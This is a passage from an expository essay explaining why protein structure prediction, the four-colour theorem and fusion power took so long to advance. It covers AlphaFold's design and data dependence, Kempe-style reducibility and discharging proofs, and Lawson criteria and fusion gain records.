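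To find these pairs, a program searches databases for related sequences and lines them up in rows, so that each column holds the same position in every species. Positions that change together are likely to be neighbours in the folded shape. Once enough neighbours are known, only a few folds remain possible, so the program avoids the blind search that Levinthal objected to.

AlphaFold 1 worked in separate stages. It first reduced the aligned sequences to statistics on how strongly each pair of positions changed together. A neural network then used these statistics to predict the distance between every pair of residues. Finally, a standard optimisation procedure adjusted a model of the chain to fit these distances as closely as possible.

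Distances predicted this way could contradict each other. For example, the network might put residue A 3 ångströms from B, B 4 ångströms from C, and A 10 ångströms from C, but no such triangle exists. DeepMind had also trained the network to get the distances right, which isn't quite the same as getting the shape right.

Jumper and colleagues called AlphaFold 2 "entirely different". It keeps the full table of aligned sequences instead of summary statistics, along with a second table that describes each pair of residues. The network repeatedly updates each table from the other. It uses attention, a technique from language processing that lets a network learn how much weight to give each piece of its input. Another part of the network then turns the result into positions for all the atoms. The program feeds its answer back in and repeats the process several times. In graphs that DeepMind showed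 at the meeting, the first pass often scored 70 to 80, and later passes brought the score above 90.

DeepMind trained this network end to end, using the error between its final predicted shape and the measured one to adjust every stage at once. The network had to produce a physically possible shape, and each stage learned to supply information the next could use.

AlphaFold 2 also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is. During the contest, DeepMind's researchers used these estimates to identify unreliable predictions and try again.

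### Fifty years of other people's work

The end-to-end idea wasn't new in 2020. AlQuraishi had built one such program, and John Ingraham and colleagues another at about the same time. Neither program could compete with the leading methods, because they made little or no use of related sequences. The idea succeeded only when combined with several things that had been building up for decades.

The most expensive of these was the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where laboratories deposit the structures they measure. It turned 55 in 2026, according to PDB-101's *Celebrating 55 Years of the PDB*. AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 of its structures, which represent some $17 billion of laboratory work at the common round figure of $100,000 each. Jumper and colleagues' AlphaFold 2 paper has 33 authors. If each had cost DeepMind $1 million a year for four years, the total would have been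 $132 million before computing costs, less than 1% of the cost of the structures.

The Wrights' 1903 machine also added only about 1% to what Maxim and Langley had spent. But the brothers didn't need most of that earlier spending, whereas AlphaFold 2 needed measured structures to learn from. Most of the people who measured them were trying to understand a particular enzyme or design a drug, not to predict structures. Someone tallying the effort in structure prediction up to 2018 would therefore have counted the prediction groups and missed most of the work that mattered.

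The databases of protein sequences also grew, because reading DNA became cheap and biologists began to sequence whatever they found in soil and seawater. One of the 2020 targets, a huge protein of 2,180 residues that the organisers also handed out as nine separate pieces, shows how much related sequences mattered. Jumper and colleagues found few relatives when they searched the databases with some of the pieces, but searching with the whole protein gave them many more for four of the nine.

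DeepMind then predicted each piece again on its own, using the same network but the fuller set of related sequences. The average score over the nine pieces rose from 67.4 to 81.6, and one piece's score rose from 16.6, worse than a typical random guess, to 76.2. DeepMind's rule of thumb was that about 30 aligned sequences were enough for a good prediction.

The methods for predicting structure from those sequences also took time to develop. Researchers had known since the 1990s that touching residues change together, but their early predictions were poor because residues can also change together without touching. If A touches B and B touches C, for example, A and C tend to change together too. Around 2011 several groups worked out how to separate the direct links from the indirect ones, provided they had enough sequences. In 2016 Jinbo Xu showed that deep learning could predict which residues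 touch much more accurately, which AlQuraishi regards as deep learning's first real impact on the field.

Computing also had to become cheap enough. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 over a few weeks on 128 cores of Google's specialised AI chips, a modest amount for a large technology company in 2020 but far beyond most university groups a decade earlier. The kind of attention network it used dated only from 2017. So the necessary ingredients came together shortly before AlphaFold 2 succeeded.

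Even the experts who knew all the ingredients did not see a solution in about 2020 as inevitable. In 2008 CASP's organisers had added a contest for refining rough predictions, on the theory that methods based on data would stop improving and only physics could supply the last details. AlQuraishi says he might have argued the same. AlphaFold 2 reached atomic detail with hardly any explicit physics, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded that the assumption had been wrong. The field had overestimated the remaining difficulty because it was wrong about what kind of work was left.

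In the 2004 contest, Baker's laboratory predicted the structure of one small protein to within 1.5 ångströms without a template. Baker Lab's *The first close to atomic-level resolution, blind ab initio structure prediction* describes this as the first such result. It showed that near-atomic accuracy was possible in a favourable case, but nobody could achieve it routinely for the next sixteen years.

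The failures since 2020 are further evidence of how much the data mattered. RNA, a molecule related to DNA, also folds into complicated shapes, and researchers hoped to repeat AlphaFold's success with it. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report that in the 2024 contest almost all predictions for RNA without a known template were poor, and that deep learning did no better than older methods. RNA may be a harder problem, but they think the more likely reason is that the archive holds far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. Only 116 new RNA-only entries were released in 2024.

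General-purpose AI models show a similar dependence on stored data. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested how well AI agents that write their own code could predict protein structures. The agents did reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases, and much worse without it.

All this fits a tool-gated problem, one that researchers can hardly solve until some instrument, dataset or technique is available. In this case, much of the tool was other people's accumulated work. DeepMind's new design still made a large difference, since its competitors in 2020 had access to the same public data and finished far behind. But in 1990 the same design would have had very little data to learn from.

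### Is the problem solved?

CASP's organisers declared in 2020 that the results were a solution, "at least for single proteins". AlQuraishi agreed, though he half wished that nobody had used the word, because people use "protein folding" for at least five problems. These include predicting the shape of one compact section of a protein, of a whole protein, or of several proteins joined together; finding all the shapes that a flexible protein switches between; and explaining how a chain folds. AlphaFold 2 dealt with compact sections and whole proteins, but it needed related sequences to do so, and a purist might ask for a prediction from one sequence alone.

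AlQuraishi defended the word "solution" by distinguishing engineering problems from scientific ones. Experts know what has to be done to solve an engineering problem, even if the work is enormous, whereas nobody knows the route to solving a scientific problem, so it may take a year or a century. He argued that AlphaFold 2 had turned most of the remaining problems into engineering, except for the folding process and possibly flexible proteins.

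Six years later, his view looks about half right. For single proteins, there isn't much left to do. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan and Grishin, 2025) reports that competitors in the 2024 contest got every target's fold right. Accuracy has barely changed since 2022, probably because the predictions are already about as close to the measured structures as measurement error allows. Most of the weaker results were for proteins with more than 500 residues.

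Predictions of protein complexes, in which several chains fit together, had improved only a little in 2020, which also fits his argument. By 2022 researchers had adapted AlphaFold to complexes, and accuracy rose sharply. In 2024 the typical score for how well the predicted contacts between chains matched the real ones was about 0.8 out of 1. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think scores could rise further before measurement error limits them, so predictions of complexes haven't yet reached that limit, although predictions of single proteins have.

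The average also hides some complexes that remain very difficult to predict. An antibody and the virus it attacks haven't evolved together over millions of years, as the parts of a single protein have, so their sequences offer few clues about where they touch. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, the assessors' report, calls complexes "an unsolved challenge". More than 30% of the 2024 targets, especially those with antibodies, were highly challenging, and each research team predicted only about a quarter of these correctly. If this were only an engineering problem, progress would probably be steadier, though six years is a short time to judge.

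Prediction has been less successful for flexible proteins. Many proteins work by switching between shapes, whereas Anfinsen's hypothesis assumed one shape per sequence. One of the 2020 targets was a transporter that opens first to one side of a cell membrane and then to the other. AlphaFold 2's first five predictions all showed practically the same shape. Jumper and colleagues could get the other shape only by supplying templates for it and discarding most of the 5,702 aligned sequences, which had been outweighing the templates. In 2024 the assessors counted ten targets with several distinct shapes and judged five of them partial successes. Predictors achieved high accuracy on a previously unknown shape in only one case, and even that one had distant relatives in the archive.

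Drug designers want to know how a small molecule sits in a protein. In 2024 AlphaFold 3, a later version from DeepMind, placed about half of the test molecules accurately enough for a chemist to use, and those were relatively easy cases. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company, reported more than double AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of this kind.

CASP (2026) describes enormous improvements in 2020 and 2022, followed by what looks like a "performance plateau" in 2024. The organisers aimed the 2026 contest at the remaining weaknesses, with antibodies, drug molecules, RNA, flexible proteins and very large proteins as priorities.

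Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, reported for the Xinhua news agency on 30 November that a Chinese team took several first places in that contest, including those for single proteins and for complexes with antibodies. The team ran several prediction programs in parallel and selected the best candidates. The rankings show only who came first, not whether the plateau is over. But combining existing programs sounds more like the gradual improvement of 2024, when most of the successful groups built on AlphaFold, than the sudden jump of 2020.

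Levinthal's puzzle of how a protein chain folds in a fraction of a second is also still open. AlphaFold 2 predicts the final structure but doesn't show how the chain reaches it, and the repeated passes through its network don't correspond to stages of real folding. AlQuraishi wouldn't guess whether explaining the folding process would take five years, ten or a hundred.

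## Why did the four-colour theorem wait until 1976?

Researchers in protein structure prediction could see their scores rise towards a pass mark. Mathematicians working on the four-colour theorem also had a number that rose over the decades, but it was almost useless for judging how close they were to a proof.

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to give neighbouring regions different colours on any flat map, real or invented, as long as each region is in one piece. Two regions are neighbours only if they share a stretch of border. Scientific American's *How a Doodler's Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math* gives the example of Utah and New Mexico, which can have the same colour because they touch only at a corner.

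Francis Guthrie, a former mathematics student, noticed in 1852 that he needed only four colours to colour a map of the counties of England. His brother asked the London mathematician Augustus De Morgan about it, and De Morgan wrote to William Rowan Hamilton in Dublin the same day. MacTutor's *The four colour theorem* quotes Hamilton's reply that he was "not likely to attempt your quaternion of colour very soon".

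Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, reports that mathematicians made no progress on the problem until 1878, when Arthur Cayley raised it again at the London Mathematical Society. A year later Alfred Kempe, a barrister who had studied under Cayley, published a proof. Mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood found a fatal error. Heawood rescued enough of the argument to prove that five colours always suffice.

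For 37 of the 124 years between the question and the proof, mathematicians either gave the problem little attention or thought Kempe had solved it. Counting those years as failed effort overstates how much work had gone into the problem.

### Kempe's plan

Every correct proof since has followed Kempe's basic plan. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with as few regions as possible, so every map with fewer regions needs only four. The aim is to show that this smallest counterexample can't exist.

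Mathematicians can assume that exactly three regions meet at each junction of borders. If more than three meet, shifting the borders slightly splits the junction into several where only three do. This only adds neighbours, so it can't make the map easier to colour.

Mathematicians then look for small patches of regions, called configurations. A configuration is reducible if the smallest counterexample can't contain it. A list of configurations is unavoidable if every map contains at least one of them. An unavoidable list of reducible configurations proves the theorem, because the smallest counterexample would have to contain one of them but can't contain any.

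Kempe's list consisted of regions with two, three, four or five sides. The first two cases are easy. If a region with three sides is removed, four colours are enough for the smaller map. The region's neighbours use at most three of them, which leaves one for the region when it is put back.

A region with four sides may have neighbours of all four colours, say red, blue, green and yellow in order around it. Kempe started at the red neighbour and traced every region he could reach through red and green regions alone. If this chain didn't include the green neighbour on the opposite side, he could swap red and green along it, which turned the red neighbour green and freed red for the middle region. If the chain did include the green neighbour, it separated the blue neighbour from the yellow one. He could then swap blue and yellow in the chain that started at the blue neighbour, which freed blue.

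A region with five sides has five neighbours, so at least two share a colour, and Kempe sometimes needed two swaps to free a colour for the region. Rutherford (2026), in *The Four Colour Theorem at Fifty*, explains that the first swap can break the chain that the second depends on. Gonthier, in *Formal Proof*, writes that the error took "almost a century to fix". Nobody could show that a lone five-sided region is reducible, so mathematicians had to replace it on the list with larger configurations.

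### Why the charges add up to 12

To show that a list is unavoidable, mathematicians use a method called discharging, which Heinrich Heesch published in 1969. Each region with k sides gets a charge of 6 − k, so a five-sided region gets 1, a six-sided region gets 0, and a seven-sided region gets −1. For any map, the charges add up to 12.

This follows from Euler's formula, which connects the number of meeting points V, borders E and regions F, counting the area outside the map as a region:

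V − E + F = 2

Three borders leave each meeting point and each border has two ends, so 3V = 2E, or V = 2E/3. Putting this into Euler's formula gives F = 2 + E/3, and therefore 6F = 12 + 2E. Each border is a side of two regions, so the regions have 2E sides between them. The total charge is six for each region minus the number of sides:

6F − 2E = 12

A cube is a simple check. It has six four-sided faces, so the total is 6 × 2 = 12.

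Since the total charge is positive, at least one region must have a positive charge and therefore fewer than six sides, so Kempe's list was unavoidable.

In 1904 Paul Wernicke, a doctoral student in Göttingen, replaced the five-sided region on Kempe's list with two larger configurations: two adjacent five-sided regions, and a five-sided region next to a six-sided one. Wilson uses discharging to show that the new list is unavoidable too. Suppose a map contains neither configuration and no region with fewer than five sides. Every neighbour of a five-sided region then has at least seven sides. Let each five-sided region give a fifth of a unit of charge to each of its five neighbours.

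The five-sided regions end with a charge of 0. The six-sided regions have no five-sided neighbours, so they receive nothing and stay at 0. A seven-sided region starts at −1. No two five-sided regions can be next to each other, so at most three of its seven neighbours have five sides, and it ends with at most −1 + 3/5 = −2/5. Larger regions end even lower. No region now has a positive charge, but moving charge doesn't change the total, which must still be 12, so no such map can exist.

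Wernicke hoped in vain that his new configurations would also turn out to be reducible. Appel and Haken's proof used the same kind of argument, but with 487 rules for moving charge instead of one.

### A number that kept rising

Meanwhile, mathematicians proved the theorem for larger and larger maps. MacTutor gives these dates and sizes, though Wilson credits Ore and Stemple with 40 regions:

| Year | Mathematicians | Four colours suffice for every map with up to |
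|---|---|---|
| 1922 | Franklin | 25 regions |
| 1926 | Reynolds | 27 regions |
| 1940 | Winn | 35 regions |
| 1970 | Ore and Stemple | 39 regions |
| 1976 | Mayer | 95 regions |

Such results follow from the charges. The smallest counterexample has no region with fewer than five sides, so only five-sided regions have a positive charge, of one unit each. The total charge is 12, so there must be at least twelve of these regions. The valid parts of Kempe's argument therefore already prove the theorem for every map with up to 11 regions. The counterexample cannot contain any reducible configuration, so each further one found forces it to be bigger.

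Extending this series could not have proved the theorem, because the theorem covers maps of every size. Even if mathematicians had proved it for all maps with up to a million regions, a larger map could still have been a counterexample.

The series was also a poor warning that a proof was near. From 1922 to 1970 the number rose by 14, or about 0.3 a year, so anyone extending the trend would have expected about 41 by 1976. By AI Impacts' measure of discontinuities, Mayer's 95 was a jump equal to about 186 years of progress at the earlier rate, but it came in the same year as the full proof. Mayer was an expert on discharging, so both results probably benefited from the same improvement in methods.

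It would have been more informative to know how large the configurations in a proof had to be and how large a configuration anyone could check.

### The cost of a longer boundary

In 1913 the American mathematician George Birkhoff showed that a cluster of four five-sided regions is reducible. Six regions surround this cluster, and there are 31 essentially different ways to colour them. Sixteen of these colourings extend to the cluster directly, and the other 15 do so after some of Kempe's swaps.

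The work grows quickly with the number of regions around the configuration. Each extra region roughly triples the number of colourings and, as Appel and Haken found, quadruples the computing time.

| Boundary length | Colourings to check | Time to test one configuration |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 31 | Feasible by hand in 1913 |
| 12 | 22,144 | About 6 hours on a university computer in the 1960s |
| 13 | 66,430 | 16 to 61 hours on the same computer |
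| 14 | 199,291 | 26 hours for one hard case on a top machine in 1971; usually under a minute on a 1990s workstation |
| 16 | About 1.8 million | A few minutes on average by 2009 |
| 18 | About 16 million | Over 100 hours, by Appel and Haken's estimate for 1970s machines |

Heesch was convinced in the 1940s that an unavoidable list of reducible configurations existed. Haken, then a student in Kiel, heard him lecture in 1948 and later recalled that Heesch expected about ten thousand cases and had checked five hundred, at about one a day. At that rate the rest would have taken 26 years, and the larger configurations would have been far slower to check. Appel and Haken later estimated that checking the computer's output for one of the harder cases by hand would take about five years of full-time work.

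In the 1960s Edward F. Moore of the University of Wisconsin drew a map that contained no reducible configuration with a boundary of 11 or less. Every unavoidable list of reducible configurations must therefore include at least one with a boundary of 12 or more, which means checking over 22,000 colourings. Kempe's 1879 plan was sound in outline, but nobody could realistically have carried it out before computers existed.

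Early computers weren't enough either. Karl Dürre, a schoolteacher with a mathematics degree, wrote a program for Heesch and was running it in Hanover by November 1965. The machine couldn't handle a boundary of 14. He and Heesch estimated that ten thousand cases might take 50,000 hours, or nearly six years non-stop. They moved to a much faster computer at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. It could handle a boundary of 14, and they used it to confirm that more than a thousand configurations were reducible.

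In 1970 Heesch used a new discharging rule to produce a list of about 8,900 configurations, some with boundaries of 18. Appel and Haken later calculated that even if a configuration with a boundary of 14 took only 25 minutes to check on average, one with a boundary of 18 would take 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 times as long, or more than 100 hours. A thousand of those would take a fast computer about eleven years, and no existing computer had enough storage.

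For a short time in 1971, the list seemed unnecessary. Yoshio Shimamoto, who ran the Brookhaven computer centre, proved that the whole theorem would follow if one horseshoe-shaped configuration passed a test of reducibility. Heesch recognised it as one that had already passed. Rumours of a proof spread, but Shimamoto had the configuration checked again, and after 26 hours of computing it failed the test.

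### How Appel and Haken got the boundary down to 14

After the horseshoe episode, Haken told an audience in Illinois that he was giving up until computers improved, because experts had said nobody could program his ideas. Kenneth Appel, an experienced programmer in the audience, thought the experts were wrong and offered to help.

Other researchers were collecting hundreds of reducible configurations, hoping to assemble them into an unavoidable list. Haken started from the list, and said of this choice, "The weakest point is always the one you should improve." Heesch had noticed three features that seemed to stop a configuration from being reducible, so testing any configuration with one of them would probably waste computer time. Appel and Haken therefore looked for an unavoidable list of configurations without these features, and left most of the reducibility tests until later.

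Appel and Haken started in late 1972, changing the discharging rules every couple of weeks and running the program again. By late 1974 they had proved that a list of the kind they wanted existed. They then tried the easier case of maps in which no two five-sided regions are neighbours, which took 47 configurations, and guessed that the full problem would be about fifty times as hard. The guess was too optimistic, but it gave them an estimate of the remaining work, which nobody could get from the number of regions.

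In late 1975 Appel and Haken let charge jump over six-sided regions, which had been blocking its movement. Rewriting the program would have been a huge job, so they did the final discharging by hand, and found so many improvements that they could keep the boundary of every configuration to 14 regions or fewer. They also stopped testing any configuration that took more than 90 minutes on one computer or 30 minutes on a faster one. Unlike Shimamoto, they didn't need any particular configuration to work, because they could usually find a replacement easily.

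The tests took about 1,200 hours of computer time, and Wilson thinks probably no other institution would have provided so much. In March 1976 the university's administrators bought a powerful new computer, and Appel was almost the only scientist who could get it to work properly. He and Haken reckoned it saved them two years. They finished the list of 1,936 configurations in late June.

Several rivals were close. Frank Allaire at the University of Waterloo had better methods for testing reducibility and expected to finish within months. Ted Swart, a former chemist in Rhodesia, was working along similar lines and had pooled his results with Allaire's. People expected Walter Stromquist, a doctoral student at Harvard, to finish within a year. *A new proof of the four-colour theorem* (1996) cites Allaire's "Another proof of the four colour theorem", so his confidence seems to have been justified.

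If Appel and Haken had given up, someone else would probably have proved the theorem by about 1977. When several groups approach the same goal within a year or so after a century of failure, something they all share has usually changed. These groups all had Heesch's published method and computers that could now handle a boundary of 13 or 14. This makes the theorem a fairly clear example of a tool-gated problem.

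But better ideas also reduced how much computing the proof needed. On a 1990s workstation, checking a configuration with a boundary of 14 usually took less than a minute, so a boundary of 18 would have taken about four hours if the time kept quadrupling with each unit of length. A thousand such checks would have taken one machine roughly six months. Heesch's list might have become practical to check in the 1990s, provided that its configurations were reducible and the machines had enough memory. By shortening the boundaries, Appel and Haken may have saved about twenty years of waiting for hardware.

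Even experts who knew the strategy didn't expect the proof. In 1974 Bill Tutte, a leading graph theorist, wrote that people who pursued this approach were real optimists. When Appel and Haken announced their result, the New York Times at first refused to report it because proofs of the theorem "were all false anyway", according to Scientific American. Tutte, however, quickly accepted the proof.

### Shorter proofs and faster colouring

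Many mathematicians disliked the proof because nobody could check the computer's work by hand. Appel's daughter Laurel spent a month going through 700 pages of the part that people could check and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors. She corrected all but 50 herself, and repairing the rest took five days. Nobody has since found a significant error.

In 1993 four other mathematicians tried to read the 1976 proof and soon gave up. They decided it would be easier to make their own, which took a year. Their proof, published in *The Four-Colour Theorem* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 1997), followed the same plan with 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules, and a computer could check both halves.

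Their proof also provides a faster way to colour a map. The time needed grows with the fourth power of the number of regions under Appel and Haken's method, but only with the square under the newer one. Wilson calculates that a computer running a million steps a second would take more than eleven days to colour a map of 1,000 regions with Appel and Haken's method, and one second with the newer method.

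Readers still had to trust that the programs were correct, and running a faulty program twice usually gives the same wrong answer. In 2005 Gonthier removed most of this doubt by writing the theorem and its whole proof in Coq, a system that checks every logical step by computer. Of the 633 configurations, 137 had boundaries of 14, and proving one of these reducible involves about 20 million cases.

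John Steinberger's *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) proved the theorem using only D-reducibility, the simplest kind of reducibility and the test that Shimamoto's horseshoe had failed. The proof needed 2,822 configurations, with boundaries of up to 16 vertices.

The earlier proofs guarantee only one place in each map where the colouring can be simplified, so a program has to find it, shrink the map slightly and start again. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of such places grows in proportion to the size of the map, and that they are far enough apart for a program to remove them all at once. To find them, the team had to look in the "flat" parts of maps, where the charge is zero and earlier proofs had found nothing to use.

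With this method, the time to colour a map of n regions grows as n log n, only slightly faster than n. In October the same team removed the extra factor in *Four-Coloring Planar Graphs in Linear Time* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026). A map with ten times as many regions now takes about ten times as long instead of 100 times, as one of the team explains in *A Famous 174-Year-Old Math Problem Just Got Its Fastest Possible Solution* (Nield, 2026). No method can improve on this except by a constant factor, because just writing down a colour for every region takes time proportional to n. However, the constant factors in the team's guarantee are enormous, so the result is mainly theoretical.

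The new proof uses 8,202 configurations with boundaries of up to 18, about as many as were on the list Heesch couldn't test in 1970. The configurations are different and serve a harder purpose, but a computer with 256 cores can run all the checks in a couple of hours. Finding the right list took months of computing.

Some mathematicians still want a different proof. The mathematician Ian Stewart complained that Appel and Haken's argument makes the theorem look like "a kind of monstrous coincidence", because it doesn't explain why such a list exists. Carsten Thomassen, one of the 2026 team, says in Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) that he would like a proof without a computer. Howlett's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (2026) reports that AI has begun to settle other old questions about graphs, including the cycle double cover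 conjecture in July. But Moore's map rules out a short list of small configurations, so a proof of the four-colour theorem that people could check by hand would almost certainly need a different strategy from Kempe's.

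## Why has fusion power kept receding?

Fusion researchers had a better measure of progress than the mathematicians working on the four-colour theorem, and for about 25 years that measure doubled faster than the number of transistors on a computer chip. Fusion power is still a long way off because the measure covers only the first of several things a power plant has to do.

Most fusion projects use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other and merge only if they collide very fast, which requires heating the fuel to more than 100 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons. Each fusion reaction produces a helium nucleus, which carries a fifth of the energy, and a neutron, which carries the rest.

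### How hot, how dense and for how long

In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out the conditions a plasma must meet to be useful as an energy source. People usually apply his method to ignition, the point at which fusion keeps the fuel hot without outside heating.

Suppose a cubic metre of plasma contains n nuclei, half of them deuterium and half tritium. The helium nuclei then heat it at the rate

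heating = (n/2) × (n/2) × ⟨σv⟩ × E

Here ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily the nuclei fuse at a given temperature, and E is the energy of one helium nucleus, 3.5 million electronvolts. The neutrons fly out without heating anything. Meanwhile the plasma loses heat at the rate

loss = 3nT / τ

The top half, 3nT, is the heat in the cubic metre. The energy confinement time, τ, is how long the plasma would take to lose that heat at its current rate. Physicists give the temperature T in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees. For heating to match the loss,

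n × τ = 12T / (⟨σv⟩ × E)

At 15 keV, the right-hand side is about 2 × 10²⁰ seconds per cubic metre. A plasma with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, far thinner than air, would have to hold its heat for about two seconds. Multiplying the right-hand side by the temperature gives a triple product of about 3 × 10²¹ keV seconds per cubic metre.

Density and confinement time can make up for each other. Wurzel and Hsu list the planned values for two tokamaks, ITER and a smaller American machine called SPARC. SPARC's plasma should be four times as dense as ITER's but hold its heat for only 0.77 seconds instead of 3.7, so density multiplied by confinement time is similar for the two machines.

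The plasma must also reach a minimum temperature, because below about 4 keV it radiates more energy as X-rays than the helium nuclei supply. Both rates grow with the square of the density, so adding fuel doesn't help, and neither does better insulation. Temperature still matters above that limit, because the fusion reactivity, ⟨σv⟩, rises about twentyfold between 5 and 15 keV. Wurzel and Hsu therefore describe two Lawson criteria, one for temperature and one for density times confinement time.

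A machine's triple product doesn't by itself show how close it is to breakeven, which also depends on the fuel's temperature. In 2018 a machine at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico achieved a triple product above 10²¹, roughly what a hot tokamak would need to break even. But its fuel was at only 2.6 keV, so it was much further from breakeven than a hot tokamak with the same triple product would be.

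### Rapid growth, then a long gap

These are some of the values that Wurzel and Hsu collected:

| Year | Machine | Temperature (keV) | Density × time (s/m³) | Triple product (keV s/m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | ZETA, Britain | 0.09 | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 0.3 | 6.8 × 10¹⁶ | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1976 | PLT, United States | 1.54 | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1984 | Alcator C, United States | 1.5 | 7.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
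| 1991 | JET, Europe | 18.6 | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ | 6.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 1995 | TFTR, United States | 43 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |
| 2027 (planned) | SPARC, United States | 20 | 3.1 × 10²⁰ | 6.2 × 10²¹ |
| 2039 (planned) | ITER, international | 20 | 3.7 × 10²⁰ | 7.4 × 10²¹ |

From T-3 to TFTR, the tokamak record rose about 40,000-fold, doubling roughly every 20 months. At that pace a tokamak would have reached SPARC's planned value around 2000. Instead TFTR, which ran at Princeton, still holds the record. (Wurzel and Hsu's table dates the record shot to February 1995, though their text gives 1996.)

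TFTR set its record partly by running at a higher temperature than is desirable in a power plant. JET, the European tokamak in England, had a lower triple product in 1997 but an energy gain of 0.63, the highest any tokamak has achieved.

Physicists planned to get the next big improvement from a much larger machine, because a larger plasma holds its heat longer. That machine, ITER, is still under construction, so the gap since JET's result doesn't reflect three decades of failed attempts to beat it. JET ran again with deuterium and tritium in 2021 and 2023 to practise long pulses for ITER. One shot released a record 69 megajoules of fusion energy, at a gain of only 0.37.

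Lasers ended the wait for breakeven:

| Date | Facility | Fusion output | Scientific energy gain (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1991 | JET | 1.7 megawatts | 0.12 |
| May 1994 | TFTR | 9.3 megawatts | 0.28 |
| October 1997 | JET | 16 megawatts | 0.63 |
| August 2021 | National Ignition Facility | 1.3 megajoules | 0.7 |
| December 2022 | National Ignition Facility | 3.1 megajoules | 1.5 |
| July 2023 | National Ignition Facility | 3.9 megajoules | 1.9 |
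| February 2024 | National Ignition Facility | 5.2 megajoules | 2.4 |
| April 2025 | National Ignition Facility | 8.6 megajoules | 4.13 |

The National Ignition Facility fires its lasers into a small metal can, which fills with X-rays. The X-rays blast the surface off a diamond capsule about two millimetres wide, and the recoil crushes the fuel inside. The fuel holds together for less than a tenth of a billionth of a second, but it is extremely dense.

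*Achievement of Target Gain Larger than Unity in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb, 2024) describes a thousandfold rise in gain over 11 years of experiments. Much of that rise came between February and August 2021, when the gain went from 0.09 to about 0.7 with almost the same laser energy. Yet the triple product rose by only about a quarter, and shots in 2017 with a gain of 0.03 had already reached similar values.

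The gain jumped because ignition is self-reinforcing. Once the helium nuclei heat the fuel faster than it cools, the fuel burns faster and makes more helium nuclei, so small improvements near that point have large effects. For the December 2022 shot, the team made the capsule about 7% thicker and raised the laser energy by about 8%, and the output more than doubled.

Small flaws affect the output just as much. The team made five similar shots after August 2021 and found that uneven compression could halve the output, while stray capsule material mixing into the fuel could cut it by a factor of five. The first shot with the new design, in September 2022, produced only 1.2 megajoules because the hot fuel was lopsided. So fusion output can jump suddenly for physical reasons, even when the engineering improves gradually.

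The April 2025 record of 8.6 megajoules still stood in March 2026 (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). In *National Ignition Facility Update*, the facility's director, Brunton (2026), explains that debris has damaged the final optics and that delays in maintenance funding kept his staff from preventing it. They have lowered the maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules during repairs. If funded, an upgrade to 2.6 megajoules should allow outputs above 30 megajoules from 2032.

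### From breakeven to a power plant

Scientific breakeven counts only the energy that reaches the fuel or target. The next stage, wall-plug gain, requires a plant to produce more electricity than it uses. According to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026), the lasers used about 422 megajoules of electricity in the December 2022 shot. The fuel released 3.15 megajoules, less than 1% of that.

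The gain that a laser plant needs just to power its own lasers is

Q = 1 / (laser efficiency × turbine efficiency)

About 0.5% of the electricity reached the target as laser light. If a turbine turned 40% of the fusion heat into electricity, this laser would need a gain of about 500 to power itself. A laser with 10% efficiency would need a gain of 25. The planned upgrade, which would produce 30 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.6 megajoules of laser light, would have a gain of only about 12. Livermore built the facility mainly for nuclear weapons research, so efficiency was never a priority, but a power company would need a different laser.

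A fusion plant must also keep running. A laser plant would need to fire 5 to 20 pulses a second, according to the news site OKDIARIO, which cites the National Ignition Facility's website. The facility ignited its fuel ten times between December 2022 and October 2025. A plant firing ten times a second would have to match that total every second, using 864,000 fuel capsules a day. At present, a flaw in one capsule can ruin a shot.

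Tokamaks have longer pulses, but JET produced its 69 megajoules in about five seconds. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, expects experimental machines to produce substantial fusion power within a decade, perhaps in bursts of no more than 20 seconds. He told the Financial Times that "you cannot sell anything" with such an intermittent source.

Running a fusion reactor for long periods damages its materials. Neutrons have no electric charge, so magnets can't hold them in. They pass into the walls, where they knock atoms out of place and make the structure radioactive. Mohamed Abdou, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, warns that a failure inside the plasma chamber could shut a plant down for months of repairs.

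Tritium supply is another problem that gets worse as reactors produce more fusion power. Tritium decays with a half-life of about 12 years, so there is very little of it in nature. A plant that produced a gigawatt of fusion heat, enough for about 400 megawatts of electricity, would burn roughly 56 kilograms of tritium a year if it ran continuously.

Engineers plan to make tritium in the plant by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when it absorbs a neutron. But each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases only one neutron, and some neutrons will miss the lithium. The plant therefore needs another material, such as beryllium or lead, that gives off extra neutrons when a neutron hits it. So far researchers have bred tritium only in the laboratory.

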